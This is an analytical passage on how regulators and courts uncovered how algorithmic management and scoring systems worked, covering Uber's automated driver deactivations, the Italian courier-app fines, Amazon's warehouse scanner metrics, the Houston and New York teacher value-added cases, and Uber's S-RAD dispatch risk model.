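A company also risks a larger financial penalty by refusing an inspector access than by refusing a driver an explanation. Denying an authority access can lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. For Uber, the maximum would be about €1.78 billion, based on its 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The penalties that an Amsterdam court imposed in 2023 for withholding an explanation from two drivers come to about €1.5 million a year.

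Workers can complain to an authority, but they can't require an inspection or decide what it covers. According to official statistics cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. An authority investigates whether a company broke the law, and it can often decide this without measuring how many mistakes the software makes. Under Dutch law, a company facing a fine can refuse to make statements about the suspected violation, but it must generally still hand over existing records.

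### One complaint and three fines

The largest inspection case about algorithmic management began with Brahim Ben Ali, a French driver. Uber deactivated his account in 2019, and he gathered testimony from about 170 other drivers, according to TechRepublic's *Uber Fined $966M*. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association, helped the drivers obtain their data. The French human rights league then complained to the CNIL on their behalf in June 2020 and again in September 2021, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *290m fine imposed on Uber by Dutch data protection watchdog* (2024). PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates the first complaint to 2019, but the CNIL, which received it, gives 2020.

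Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the GDPR put the Dutch data protection authority in charge. The authority opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. A month earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had accepted Uber's account of how its staff reviewed deactivations. Uber continued the practices at issue until 2022.

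The CNIL helped carry out the checks and analyse the evidence, and later examined the draft decision. The Dutch authority split the complaint into three cases. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over transparency and €290 million in 2024 over data transfers to the United States. It decided the third case, on automated deactivations, on 17 August 2026, more than five years after the investigation began. It announced the fine of €824,990,000 four days later.

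### What the Dutch authority found

According to the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, the finding covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and could deactivate an account permanently if the driver's ratings stayed low.

| Reason for deactivation | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Automated, according to the authority | Not among the violations |
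| Low ratings | Automated, according to the authority | Automated, according to the authority, but Uber denies this |

Sterling, who read the decision for the news agency Reuters, reports on it in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber suspended some drivers because its systems had classified them as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, or as accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Both classifications depend on the driver's intentions. Location data can show that a driver took a route 3 km longer than the usual one, but not whether she wanted a higher fare or the passenger asked her to avoid a closed bridge. According to the regulator, nobody considered this before the drivers lost access to the app.

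Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch privacy authority, said of the deactivated drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026) reports that this kept drivers from properly understanding and challenging those decisions.

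The published findings do not include an error rate. If the software suspended 1,000 drivers for taking detours, the violation would be the same whether 10 or 500 of them were innocent, because the GDPR restricts automating such decisions even when they are correct.

### How the authority could tell that nobody decided

The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, explain that the software tracked drivers' behaviour and reviews and automatically deactivated drivers based on what it detected. The official summaries don't give the evidence for this conclusion, so the public can't tell whether the Dutch authority relied mainly on Uber's logs, internal documents or staff statements.

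It is much easier for an inspector to prove that a process has no human review than to prove that employees review cases badly. A low reversal rate can mean either that the employees are careless or that the software is accurate. But suppose a log shows that software flagged a driver at 03:12:04 and an automated process blocked her account at 03:12:05. Nobody could have read her file in that second. If thousands of entries look the same, and the company's own description of the process includes no step for an employee, the company has little basis for claiming that employees review the decisions.

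The authority also had more to prove than the drivers who won on appeal in 2023. The drivers needed only a credible initial case, and they won because Uber couldn't rebut it. An authority that imposes a fine must establish the violation. If its finding that no human intervened survives court review, that finding is therefore stronger evidence than the Court of Appeal's conclusion that Uber had not shown meaningful intervention. Two authorities analysed the evidence, which makes a simple mistake less likely, though both were on the same side of the case.

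### Uber's defence

Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review. Brief suspensions can still be automated, as the authority found these were, but their length matters because Article 22 covers only decisions with a significant effect. A driver who loses an hour of work has a weaker case than one who loses a month.

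Even if suspensions were usually brief, as Uber said, a few long ones could account for most of the time that drivers were locked out. If 950 out of 1,000 suspensions lasted two hours and the other 50 lasted three weeks, the 50 long ones would make up 93% of that time. Readers would need the full distribution of suspension lengths to assess Uber's point, and Uber could calculate it from its records.

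The authority found that a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber directly denied this, saying it had never automated such decisions. The two might mean different things by "decision". If an employee approved a list of names that the software had compiled, Uber might consider that a human decision and the authority might not. But that explanation fits poorly with a finding that no human intervened at all. The authority's evidence matters most on this point, which is also where the public knows least about it.

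Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority's announcement of its 2023 fine, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, reported that Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of those earlier infringements. If the number was similar in 2021, Uber deactivated about one driver in 950 for low ratings that year.

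This figure is useful, and the employment-status trials never produced one like it, but Uber chose it. It covers only one of the five years and leaves out temporary suspensions, which probably affected many more people. According to PPC Land, the authority has not published its own count of affected drivers.

Uber's last argument was that the authority had "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago", as ABC News reported in *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber's description of the policies as discontinued is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never automated permanent deactivations, though Uber may have meant only temporary suspensions. Either way, the statement is a fairly clear admission that Uber changed how it deactivated drivers, so the decision is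 not evidence of how the software behaves now.

### Why the three Dutch findings differ

The Dutch authority's finding mostly concerns practices other than those the Amsterdam courts considered in 2021 and 2023, so it does not settle the dispute in those cases.

| | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Data protection authority, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose accounts | Four drivers, in Britain and Portugal | The same four drivers | Drivers on Uber's platform, after complaints from 171 in France |
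| Evidence about human review | Uber's description, which the drivers did not contest | Uber's description, which the drivers contested and Uber did not back with figures | An investigation by the authority, with help from the CNIL |
| Temporary blocks for suspected fraud | Effect not significant enough | Effect significant | Automated, with a significant effect |
| Permanent deactivation for fraud | Decided by people | Solely automated for three drivers, but not for the fourth | Not among the violations |
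| Deactivation for low ratings | Not at issue | Not at issue | Automated, both temporary and permanent |

(The table leaves out the District Court's default judgment of February 2021.)

The 2021 and 2023 rulings on permanent deactivation for fraud differed because of the evidence and who had to provide it. Both courts considered the same four account closures and the same team in Kraków, but only the Court of Appeal required Uber to provide evidence for its description of the team's work.

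The regulator's decision to fine Uber is compatible with both the company's claim that its staff in Kraków reviewed every permanent closure for fraud and the Court of Appeal's doubts about how much that review was worth. The CNIL and the EDPB do not list permanent closures for fraud among the violations, although the French complaint covered both temporary and permanent disconnections. The investigators may have found that people really reviewed those closures, been unable to prove otherwise, or left the question aside.

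Temporary blocks for suspected fraud are the only practice that all three considered. The facts changed very little from one to the next, because Uber itself said in the Amsterdam case that its software blocked accounts while staff investigated. The District Court disagreed with the other two on the legal question of whether a temporary block affects a driver enough for Article 22 to apply.

The authority found that, at least some of the time, software made the decision to end a low-rated driver's access to the app. In the FNV case, the District Court had recorded that a Dutch driver with an average below 4.5 could lose access, but it did not examine who or what made that decision. An inspection was probably the only way to find this out, since a driver who gets a message about his rating can't tell whether an employee or a program sent it.

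In its press release, PersonalData.IO describes the finding more broadly than the authority does. It says Uber deactivates drivers automatically, with no warning and no chance to appeal. The claim isn't limited to the kinds of deactivation the authority listed, and the present tense is misleading because the practices ended in 2022.

### What could happen to the fine on appeal

By 8 October 2026 Uber had appealed and no court had given a final ruling, according to the EDPB. Newman reports that the appeals could take several years. Ravia and Hammer note that Uber is also still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024.

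Courts often reduce or annul large GDPR fines. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced by then had been annulled or was being challenged. But courts can overturn a fine for reasons unrelated to what the software did. A court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI because it thought the Italian authority lacked jurisdiction.

Uber's objections could affect the fine or the factual findings. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, slightly less than half the maximum. A court could find this disproportionate and reduce it without changing the factual findings. If the court instead accepted that an employee had approved each permanent closure for low ratings, it would be rejecting one of the authority's main findings. The court's reasons would therefore probably be better evidence of how Uber treated its drivers than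 the final amount of the fine.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on automation alone even if a person could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. The finding that no person intervened would no longer be enough to establish a violation.

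None of the fine goes to the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. It would be separate from the suit by WIE International, which concerns how Uber's software sets pay and assigns trips. The 2026 decision doesn't cover pay-setting or trip assignment, although both affect every driver on every trip.

### Italian inspections of Foodinho and Deliveroo

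Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected Deliveroo and Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, in mid-2019, more than a year before the Bologna court ruled on Deliveroo's booking system.

On 10 June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. The company then had about 19,000 couriers in Italy and used a score based partly on customers' and restaurants' feedback to decide who could book working hours first. The Garante found that Foodinho had not adequately explained the system to couriers or made sure its results were accurate. Couriers also had no proper way to get a person to intervene or to contest a decision, even one that shut them out of work. The authority ordered the company to correct these failings and prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings.

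The lawsuits had dealt little with accuracy, but the Garante asked what Foodinho had done to check its scores. It found that the safeguards were missing, but a system without them can still be accurate most of the time.

Six weeks later, on 22 July 2021, the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in a case that covered about 8,000 couriers. It found that Deliveroo's app recorded each courier's location every 12 seconds and that the company kept all the routes for six months. Deliveroo would therefore have about 156,000 positions on file for a courier who worked 20 hours a week. The Garante considered this far more data than the company needed to assign orders.

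The Bologna unions could rely on what Deliveroo told its couriers about missed sessions, but the company had no similar reason to tell couriers how often it recorded their location. Couriers know that a delivery app uses their location, but not whether the app records it every 12 seconds or every two minutes, or when the company deletes the record.

The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a courier died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. After his death, the company messaged him that it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms and conditions. The message suggests that nobody had looked at his case, but it isn't enough to establish how the company treated other couriers.

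The investigation could. On 13 November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It found that the company used a single standard message when it blocked or deactivated accounts, and it ordered Foodinho to rewrite the message and to have trained staff review automated decisions. The company's app had also sent couriers' locations to other firms while running in the background and, until August 2023, even when it was closed. (Independent researchers had examined the app's data traffic as well.)

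The Garante also banned Foodinho from using facial recognition to check couriers' identities, because it held that the company had no adequate legal basis for processing biometric data. This doesn't conflict with the Palermo court's rejection of the unions' claim that the technology was discriminatory, since a company can lack a legal basis for collecting data even if it treats all workers equally.

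### Amazon's warehouse scanners

The French case concerned several thousand employees and temporary workers in Amazon's warehouses, rather than people working through an app. They use handheld scanners to record each item they put on a shelf, pick, or pack. The CNIL inspected the company after press reports about working conditions, and on 27 December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the warehouses, €32 million.

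The CNIL objected to three indicators that the software calculated from the scans:

| Indicator | What set it off |
|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| Latency | A scanner interruption of between one and ten minutes |
| Idle time | A scanner interruption of ten minutes or more |

The first indicator was meant to catch workers who shelved items so quickly that they were likely to make mistakes. The other two measured interruptions. If a worker scanned one item at 10:00 and the next at 10:04, the software recorded latency. If the next scan came at 10:11 instead, it recorded idle time. A toilet break, a conversation with a supervisor and a jammed conveyor belt could all look the same in this data.

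Amazon argued that it needed such systems for safety, quality and efficiency. The CNIL accepted that a warehouse of that size has to track its stock and its work closely. It objected to measuring interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every short break, and to keeping all the data and the resulting statistics for 31 days. In its view, Amazon could have managed with real-time data and weekly totals for each worker.

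Amazon called the CNIL's conclusions factually incorrect and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Much of the disagreement was about whether the monitoring was excessive, and a court could rule either way on that while accepting that the scanners measured gaps of one minute, or of 1.25 seconds. Amazon's own system defined these thresholds, so the CNIL did not have to infer them from workers' experiences. How often managers used the indicators to discipline people is harder to establish from the software alone, because it depends on what supervisors did with the figures.

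## What discovery and expert witnesses uncovered in American cases

The French case against Amazon established what the company's scanners measured, but revealed much less about how often workers lost their jobs because of poor figures. A labour dispute in the United States produced a number for such dismissals at one warehouse in Baltimore.

A former worker at an Amazon warehouse alleged to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to organise, that the company had fired them for legally protected activity. Amazon's lawyer replied in a letter that the company had dismissed "hundreds" of people at the warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. The Verge, a technology news site, reported on the letter in April 2019, and Amazon told the site that the figure was about 300 full-time workers. The warehouse employed about 2,500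 full-time workers in 2019, so the dismissals came to roughly 12% of that workforce in 13 months. The real share was probably lower, because staff turnover means that more than 2,500 people worked there over the period.

The letter described software that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon told reporters that supervisors could override the process, and denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software issued the notice and a supervisor could stop it. There is no figure for how often supervisors did so, just as there is none for Uber's team in Kraków.

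Amazon had a reason to emphasise the software when it wrote to the board, since a program that treats everyone below a certain rate alike can't single out an activist. Uber had the opposite incentive in Amsterdam, where it stood to lose if the court thought software had made the decision. A company's account of how much its managers decide therefore deserves some suspicion, whether it emphasises the managers or the software.

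### From document requests to expert testimony

Discovery lets the other side choose what to ask for, whereas Amazon decided what went into its letter. The lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers are a good example, partly because of their size. More than 3,000 passengers have sued in federal and state courts, and Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco oversees the federal cases together.

Discovery starts with preserving evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2023) required Uber to preserve relevant records, including any copies of deleted emails and Slack messages that its suppliers held on backup media. Anyone who wanted to destroy potentially relevant information had to ask a magistrate judge first. Uber sent preservation notices to about 15,700 people, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

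The plaintiffs then request documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath in depositions. The two sides usually fight over the scope of these requests. In July 2024 the magistrate judge ordered Uber to produce data on sexual assaults because the data was relevant to what the company knew, but refused the plaintiffs' request for safety reports about other matters, according to HarrisMartin's *Uber Ordered to Produce Safety Report Data for Passenger Sexual Assaults* (2024).

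The same court's *Protective Order* (2023) governs who can read the results. Its stricter level of secrecy, "attorneys' eyes only", covers material such as computer code, its revision history, formulas and research on drivers. Outside lawyers can read this material, and so can experts who sign an undertaking, but the passengers who are suing ordinarily can't. The lawyers and experts may use it only in these cases and a parallel action in the California courts. They must return or destroy it within 90 days after the litigation ends, although lawyers can keep archival copies of expert reports, which remain confidential.

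Judges enforce these limits. A plaintiffs' lawyer named Stanley found app data in the shared repository that recorded an Uber Eats delivery worker's speed, relevant to a car accident case he was also handling. The magistrate judge fined him $30,000 for breaching the order and rejected his argument that Uber was obstructing his access to documents in the other case (Pazanowski, *Attorney in Uber Assault Cases Fined $30,000 for Data Misuse*, 2026). A lawyer who learns of a useful record in one lawsuit may therefore be unable to use it in another.

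Each side then hires experts, who write reports, read each other's and answer questions under oath. Before trial, either side can ask the judge to exclude an expert. Federal judges apply the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, which requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A proposed version of *Pretrial Order No. 34* scheduled the filings on these challenges for the two months before the first federal trial against Uber. The standard keeps out speculation, but it can help a secretive defendant, because an expert who saw only part of a system has fewer facts to rely on.

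A lawsuit can take years to reach the question of how the software works. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers using Workday's hiring software turned him down, sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period. In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to identify the employers that had switched on HiredScore, a set of AI features for screening applicants. More than two years into the case, Lin was still deciding whose applications it covered, and her rulings had not established how the software scored any applicant.

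### How Houston scored its teachers

A lawsuit by teachers in Houston got further. The Houston Independent School District introduced a new appraisal system in 2011–12. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district measured it where possible with EVAAS, a "value-added" model owned by the software company SAS.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described the method in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Broadly, EVAAS compares the average growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The software then divides the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index that determines the teacher's rating:

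| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose two teachers' pupils both grow three points less than the state average. If the standard error is 1.6 for one teacher and 1.4 for the other, their indices are −1.9 and −2.1, and only the second is rated "well below". The ratings differ only because the second teacher's estimate is slightly more precise. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, wrote that there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

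The difference could matter a great deal for a teacher's job, because the school board used −2 as its cut-off for "ineffective". In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of ineffective teachers. It also evaluated principals on whether the district met this goal. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, it "exited" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers it considered ineffective.

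The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone solely because of a score, but its own documents, including one titled "Status of Low Three-year EVAAS Teachers", made this hard to believe. From district records, the president of the teachers' union identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had ended over low scores, though all 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts before formal proceedings. The district confirmed that it had sent four teachers letters citing insufficient growth "as reflected by value-added scores". In *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (2017), Ravitch, an education historian who opposes such models, writes that the district terminated 221 teachers in one year because of their scores. Smith's opinion doesn't include that figure, and the evidence he cites covers far fewer people.

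### An expert who could not reproduce the scores

The union and several teachers had sued in 2014 and asked the district for the algorithms. The district replied that these were SAS's trade secrets and that it did not have them. This was an obstacle because a party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and SAS was not a defendant. An employer that buys its software may be unable to explain its own decisions, even under a court order.

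In written answers and through its witnesses, the district admitted that it didn't check or audit the scores it received from SAS, or pay anyone else to do so, and that teachers who tried to reproduce their scores would fail. A witness named Stevens said in a deposition, "don't try to calculate your own data."

Rothstein tried to reproduce the scores and couldn't. He had far more access to the underlying code than any teacher would, but still not to the full equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. His failure is strong evidence that a teacher facing dismissal had no chance of finding a mistake. It doesn't prove that any score was wrong. He may have lacked a rule for handling missing tests, for example, which would have stopped him from reproducing even correct scores.

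The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen but would not correct them promptly. It explained in a list of frequently asked questions that recalculating one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Smith found the scores' dependence on one another more worrying than the cost, because a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to be sure of her own.

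### Why secrecy cost the district the ruling

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids public bodies from taking someone's property without due process of law, and most teachers had a property interest in their jobs under their contracts. Earlier court decisions required a school to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to point out any error.

The teachers relied mainly on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the two men had learned how the laboratory worked and could have questioned its director. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and nobody disputes what they detect, while experts disagree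 about whether value-added scores measure good teaching.

The district objected that the constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said that protecting those secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public body bases important employment decisions on an algorithm whose secrecy prevents due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". SAS could therefore keep its code secret, but the district might lose the power to use it to dismiss people.

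The district had asked Smith to decide the case without a trial, and on 4 May 2017 he refused to do so for this one claim. At that stage he had to read disputed evidence in the teachers' favour. But the district had itself conceded the most important facts, so a trial would probably not have changed them.

The teachers lost their other three claims. They argued that EVAAS was too biased and volatile to be a rational way of judging teachers, but the constitution allows governments to use what Smith called "blunt tools". Rothstein had also weakened the argument by agreeing under questioning that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith also rejected claims that the standard was too vague and that the system denied teachers equal protection. As part of the equal protection claim, the teachers alleged that the district told supervisors to bring their classroom observation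 ratings into line with the scores. The district denied it, and the evidence conflicted. If the allegation was true, the observation ratings were less independent of the scores than they appeared.

In October 2017 the district settled and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they couldn't independently test or challenge, as the American Federation of Teachers announced in *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the promise mainly affected any model it bought later. Private companies have no such constitutional duty, so an Uber driver could not bring the same claim.

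### A teacher who fell from 14 to 1

Smith's opinion separated the question of whether the software calculated a score correctly from the question of whether the score measures good teaching. The Houston teachers won on the first question. A year earlier, a teacher in New York had won on something closer to the second, without anyone examining code.

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, a suburb of New York City, since 1997. The state gave teachers a "growth score" out of 20 by comparing their pupils' progress with that of similar pupils. Justice Roger McDonough recorded her results in his *Decision, Order and Judgment* of May 2016:

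| | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth score | 14 out of 20 | 1 out of 20 |
| Rating | Effective | Ineffective |
| Pupils meeting the English standard | 68.75% | 61.1% |
| Pupils meeting the maths standard | 68.75% | 72.2% |

About 31% of students statewide met the standards. The percentages fit classes of 16 and 18 children, which would mean 11 children met the English standard each year. Her score returned to the "effective" range in 2014–15.

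Lederman submitted sworn statements from education researchers, a school principal and others. Linda Darling-Hammond of Stanford argued that small classes produce large errors, and that the state's tests can't measure growth in children who are above their grade level. For example, one of Lederman's pupils had scored 394 in maths in third grade, at the very top of the state. The model predicted 399 for the following year, but the child got two questions out of 66 wrong and scored 377. Lederman received 27 points out of 100 for this pupil.

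Aaron Pallas of Columbia University criticised how the state converted growth into ratings. The state decided in advance that 7% of teachers would be rated highly effective, 77% effective, 9% developing and 7% ineffective. Even if every pupil in New York had improved enormously, 7% of teachers would still have been rated ineffective.

The state's main expert, Daniel Sherman, worked for the firm that had built the model. He reported that 26 of the 32 pupils in Lederman's results had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. (The total of 32 probably includes separate English and maths results for the same pupils, given the size of her class.) He also picked the 100 teachers whose pupils had earlier scores most like those of Lederman's pupils, and found that only three were rated ineffective, so teaching high achievers didn't guarantee a low rating. A state official added that Lederman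 was confusing achievement with growth, since children can be far above average and still learn less than expected in a year.

The official was right about the distinction, and Sherman's numbers are hard to dismiss. If each of 32 results had an independent 50% chance of falling below those of similar pupils, 26 or more would do so in about one class in 3,700. But pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and perhaps a flu outbreak, so their results aren't independent. The ceiling on the test doesn't fully explain the drop, because her pupils were also high achievers in the year she scored 14.

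McDonough found the score "arbitrary and capricious" and set it aside. He considered the fixed percentages the most telling flaw, and criticised the state for failing to explain how a teacher with similar results could fall so far in one year. That fall is better evidence that the score was unreliable, because fixed percentages make a rating relative, but a relative rating can still be stable. According to Carol Burris, the principal, about a third of teachers moved up or down a whole category between years. Some of them may really have taught better or worse, but it is hard to believe that so many did.

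The ruling covered only Lederman's score for one year. The state had suspended the use of such scores against teachers, so McDonough declined to rule on the model itself. He also refused her request to unseal confidential data. Education Week (2016) noted that New York's model was not strictly a value-added one, which limits how far the case applies to Houston's.

### Experts who were already on a side

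Rothstein and Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher at Arizona State University, gave evidence for the teachers in both cases. According to Ravitch, Houston's experts were Tom Kane and John Friedman, economists whose research had supported value-added measures. All four had taken positions in the academic debate before lawyers approached them. Each side hires experts whose views will help it, so the number who condemn a model is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. McDonough heard from seven critics of New York's system and two defenders, one from the state's education department and one from the firm that built it.

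An expert's concessions to the opposing lawyer are more informative than testimony that helps the expert's own side. Rothstein hurt his side by admitting that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results, and the Houston district hurt its own by admitting that nobody audited the scores. Both admissions can be true, because scores can be right on average and still be badly wrong about a particular teacher.

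### Uber's model for scoring risk

Discovery against Uber has revealed more about a company's reasoning than the teachers' cases did. The plaintiffs are passengers, but one of the systems they have examined is part of dispatch, so it also affects which trips drivers get.

Uber's data scientists concluded in 2016 that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 presentation described a machine-learning model that would use 43 predictors to forecast which pairings of driver and passenger might lead to an incident, according to *Uber's festering sexual assault problem* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star. The predictors included feedback about a "creepy driver", a history of safety incidents and the number of bars near the pick-up point. Uber turned this research into Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD.

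More details emerged at the first federal test trial, in Phoenix. Jaylynn Dean alleged that her Uber driver had raped her in November 2023, and Uber maintained that she had consented. The jury watched a recorded deposition of Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science. According to Courthouse News Service's *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*, S-RAD scores each possible pairing from 0 to 1, and Uber aims for the matches with the lowest risk. The inputs include the place, the time and how often the driver seeks trips at night and on weekends. Uber can block a match if its score exceeds the threshold set for that city and time of day.

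Uber's model scored the pairing of Dean with her driver at 0.81, above the late-night average for Phoenix. Uber never told her. Wong testified that informing passengers would not be practical and that reading the score as a probability would be misleading. The score means that the model ranked the match as riskier than the usual late-night one, not that the chance of assault was 81%, which would be far too high for events this rare.

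Wong also testified that the score doesn't use the driver's gender or any past complaints against the driver. This is surprising because the 2017 design included incident history. According to The New York Times' *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*, another internal report from that year found that incidents were 12 times more likely if passengers had already reported the driver for sexual misconduct. Uber may have left complaints out because other teams deal with them or because it feared acting on false ones, but outsiders can't tell why without the later design documents.

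The most important detail for drivers is that Uber's S-RAD model treats night work as a warning sign. Under the court's definition, Uber can act on the model's scores by "downranking" a match as well as by blocking it. A driver who works Friday nights for the better pay, and who has never had a complaint, may therefore lose some offers because of her schedule and notice only a quiet evening. This evidence concerns the United States and doesn't establish that Uber used S-RAD for the European drivers who asked how dispatch worked.

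### The argument over what to do with high scores

Uber tested the system in Los Angeles in 2018 and reported internally that it had "correctly anticipated 15% of sexual assaults" on its basic service. A presentation a few months later called it potentially the "most effective intervention" for preventing them. Uber had extended it nationwide by 2022.

The 15% figure means little without the share of trips that the system flagged. If it flagged 1% of trips, assaults were 15 times as common among them as among all trips. If it flagged 15%, it did no better than picking trips at random.

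Some people at Uber thought the company was not using the scores firmly enough. In a 2024 internal document, they complained that the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". At the Dean trial, a lawyer for the plaintiff suggested that Uber could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, told The New York Times that the technology can reduce incidents overall but "cannot reliably predict" what will happen on a particular trip. She added that refusing every late-night request from a bar would leave people to drive drunk or walk home.

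Both sides could be right about the model. Suppose 100 million trips lead to 200 assaults, and half of these happen on the 10 million trips with the highest scores. The risk on those trips is one in 100,000, five times the average. Blocking them all would prevent 100 assaults, but 99,999 of every 100,000 blocked trips would have ended without one.

That calculation assumes that a blocked passenger gets no ride. Uber could often send another driver instead, though the passenger would wait longer. If the nearest driver scores 0.81 and another, four minutes further away, scores 0.4, Uber has to decide how much extra waiting a lower risk justifies. The documents are most revealing about choices like this, because the threshold reflects what Uber's managers were willing to accept, not just what the model predicted.

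Uber credits S-RAD with a 10% reduction in sexual assault reports, according to Straight Arrow News' *Court filings cite 400K sexual misconduct reports; Uber defends safety record*. The company can check this by comparing reports from other trips with those from a "holdout group," for which it calculated the scores but didn't act on them. The comparison is more reliable when the groups are large. If two equal groups produced 100 and 90 reports, chance could easily explain the gap, but it could hardly explain a gap between 10,000 and 9,000.

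No court has found that Uber misused the scores. Top Class Actions (2025) reported that Breyer dismissed product-liability claims over Uber's failure to block risky pairings in July 2025 because he considered matching a service, not a product. In February 2026, the jury in the Dean case awarded $8.5 million because the driver appeared to be acting for Uber. It rejected claims that Uber had been negligent or had designed a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026).

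Much of this evidence became public through a leak. *Uber Asks Judge To Look Into Leak Of Sealed Records To NYT* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the New York Times drew on hundreds of sealed records, and that Uber asked a judge to make lawyers in the California state cases declare that they knew nothing about the leak. Both the source and the reporter choose which parts of leaked documents readers see, so a phrase from a slide may sound worse than the full presentation would. Leaks can also expose gaps in discovery in other cases. In a Florida case, Uber had said for years that the assault records a passenger wanted were irrelevant or didn't exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Faces Discovery Abuse Claims in Suit by Rider Who Was Raped* (2025). Her lawyers then read in the newspaper that Uber had already given some of this data to the lawyers in California.

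### What Uber must now disclose about each trip

After two federal trials, Breyer decided that plaintiffs needed more of this information as a matter of routine. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026), which he signed on 1 May, requires Uber to answer a standard set of questions in every new case, under penalty of perjury. They cover:

- the S-RAD score for the trip, its components, and the day and night thresholds
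- whether the trip was in the holdout group
- every other available driver whom Uber scored for the request, with that driver's gender, score, and waiting time or distance

The last item is the kind of record the Amsterdam drivers lacked. Unlike a general description of the factors and their weights, it allows an expert to reconstruct a single dispatch decision and see whether Uber passed over a lower-risk driver, and how much longer the passenger would have waited for that driver.

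Uber must also provide the answers for 200 existing cases that the plaintiffs select, and may do so for up to 200 more that it chooses. Even 400 cases would not show how accurate the model is, because they all involve alleged assaults, and the false alarm rate depends on the millions of high-scoring trips on which nothing happened. Both sides will also pick cases that suit them. An expert would need a random sample of all trips, or the complete results for the holdout group, to test Uber's claim of a 10% reduction.

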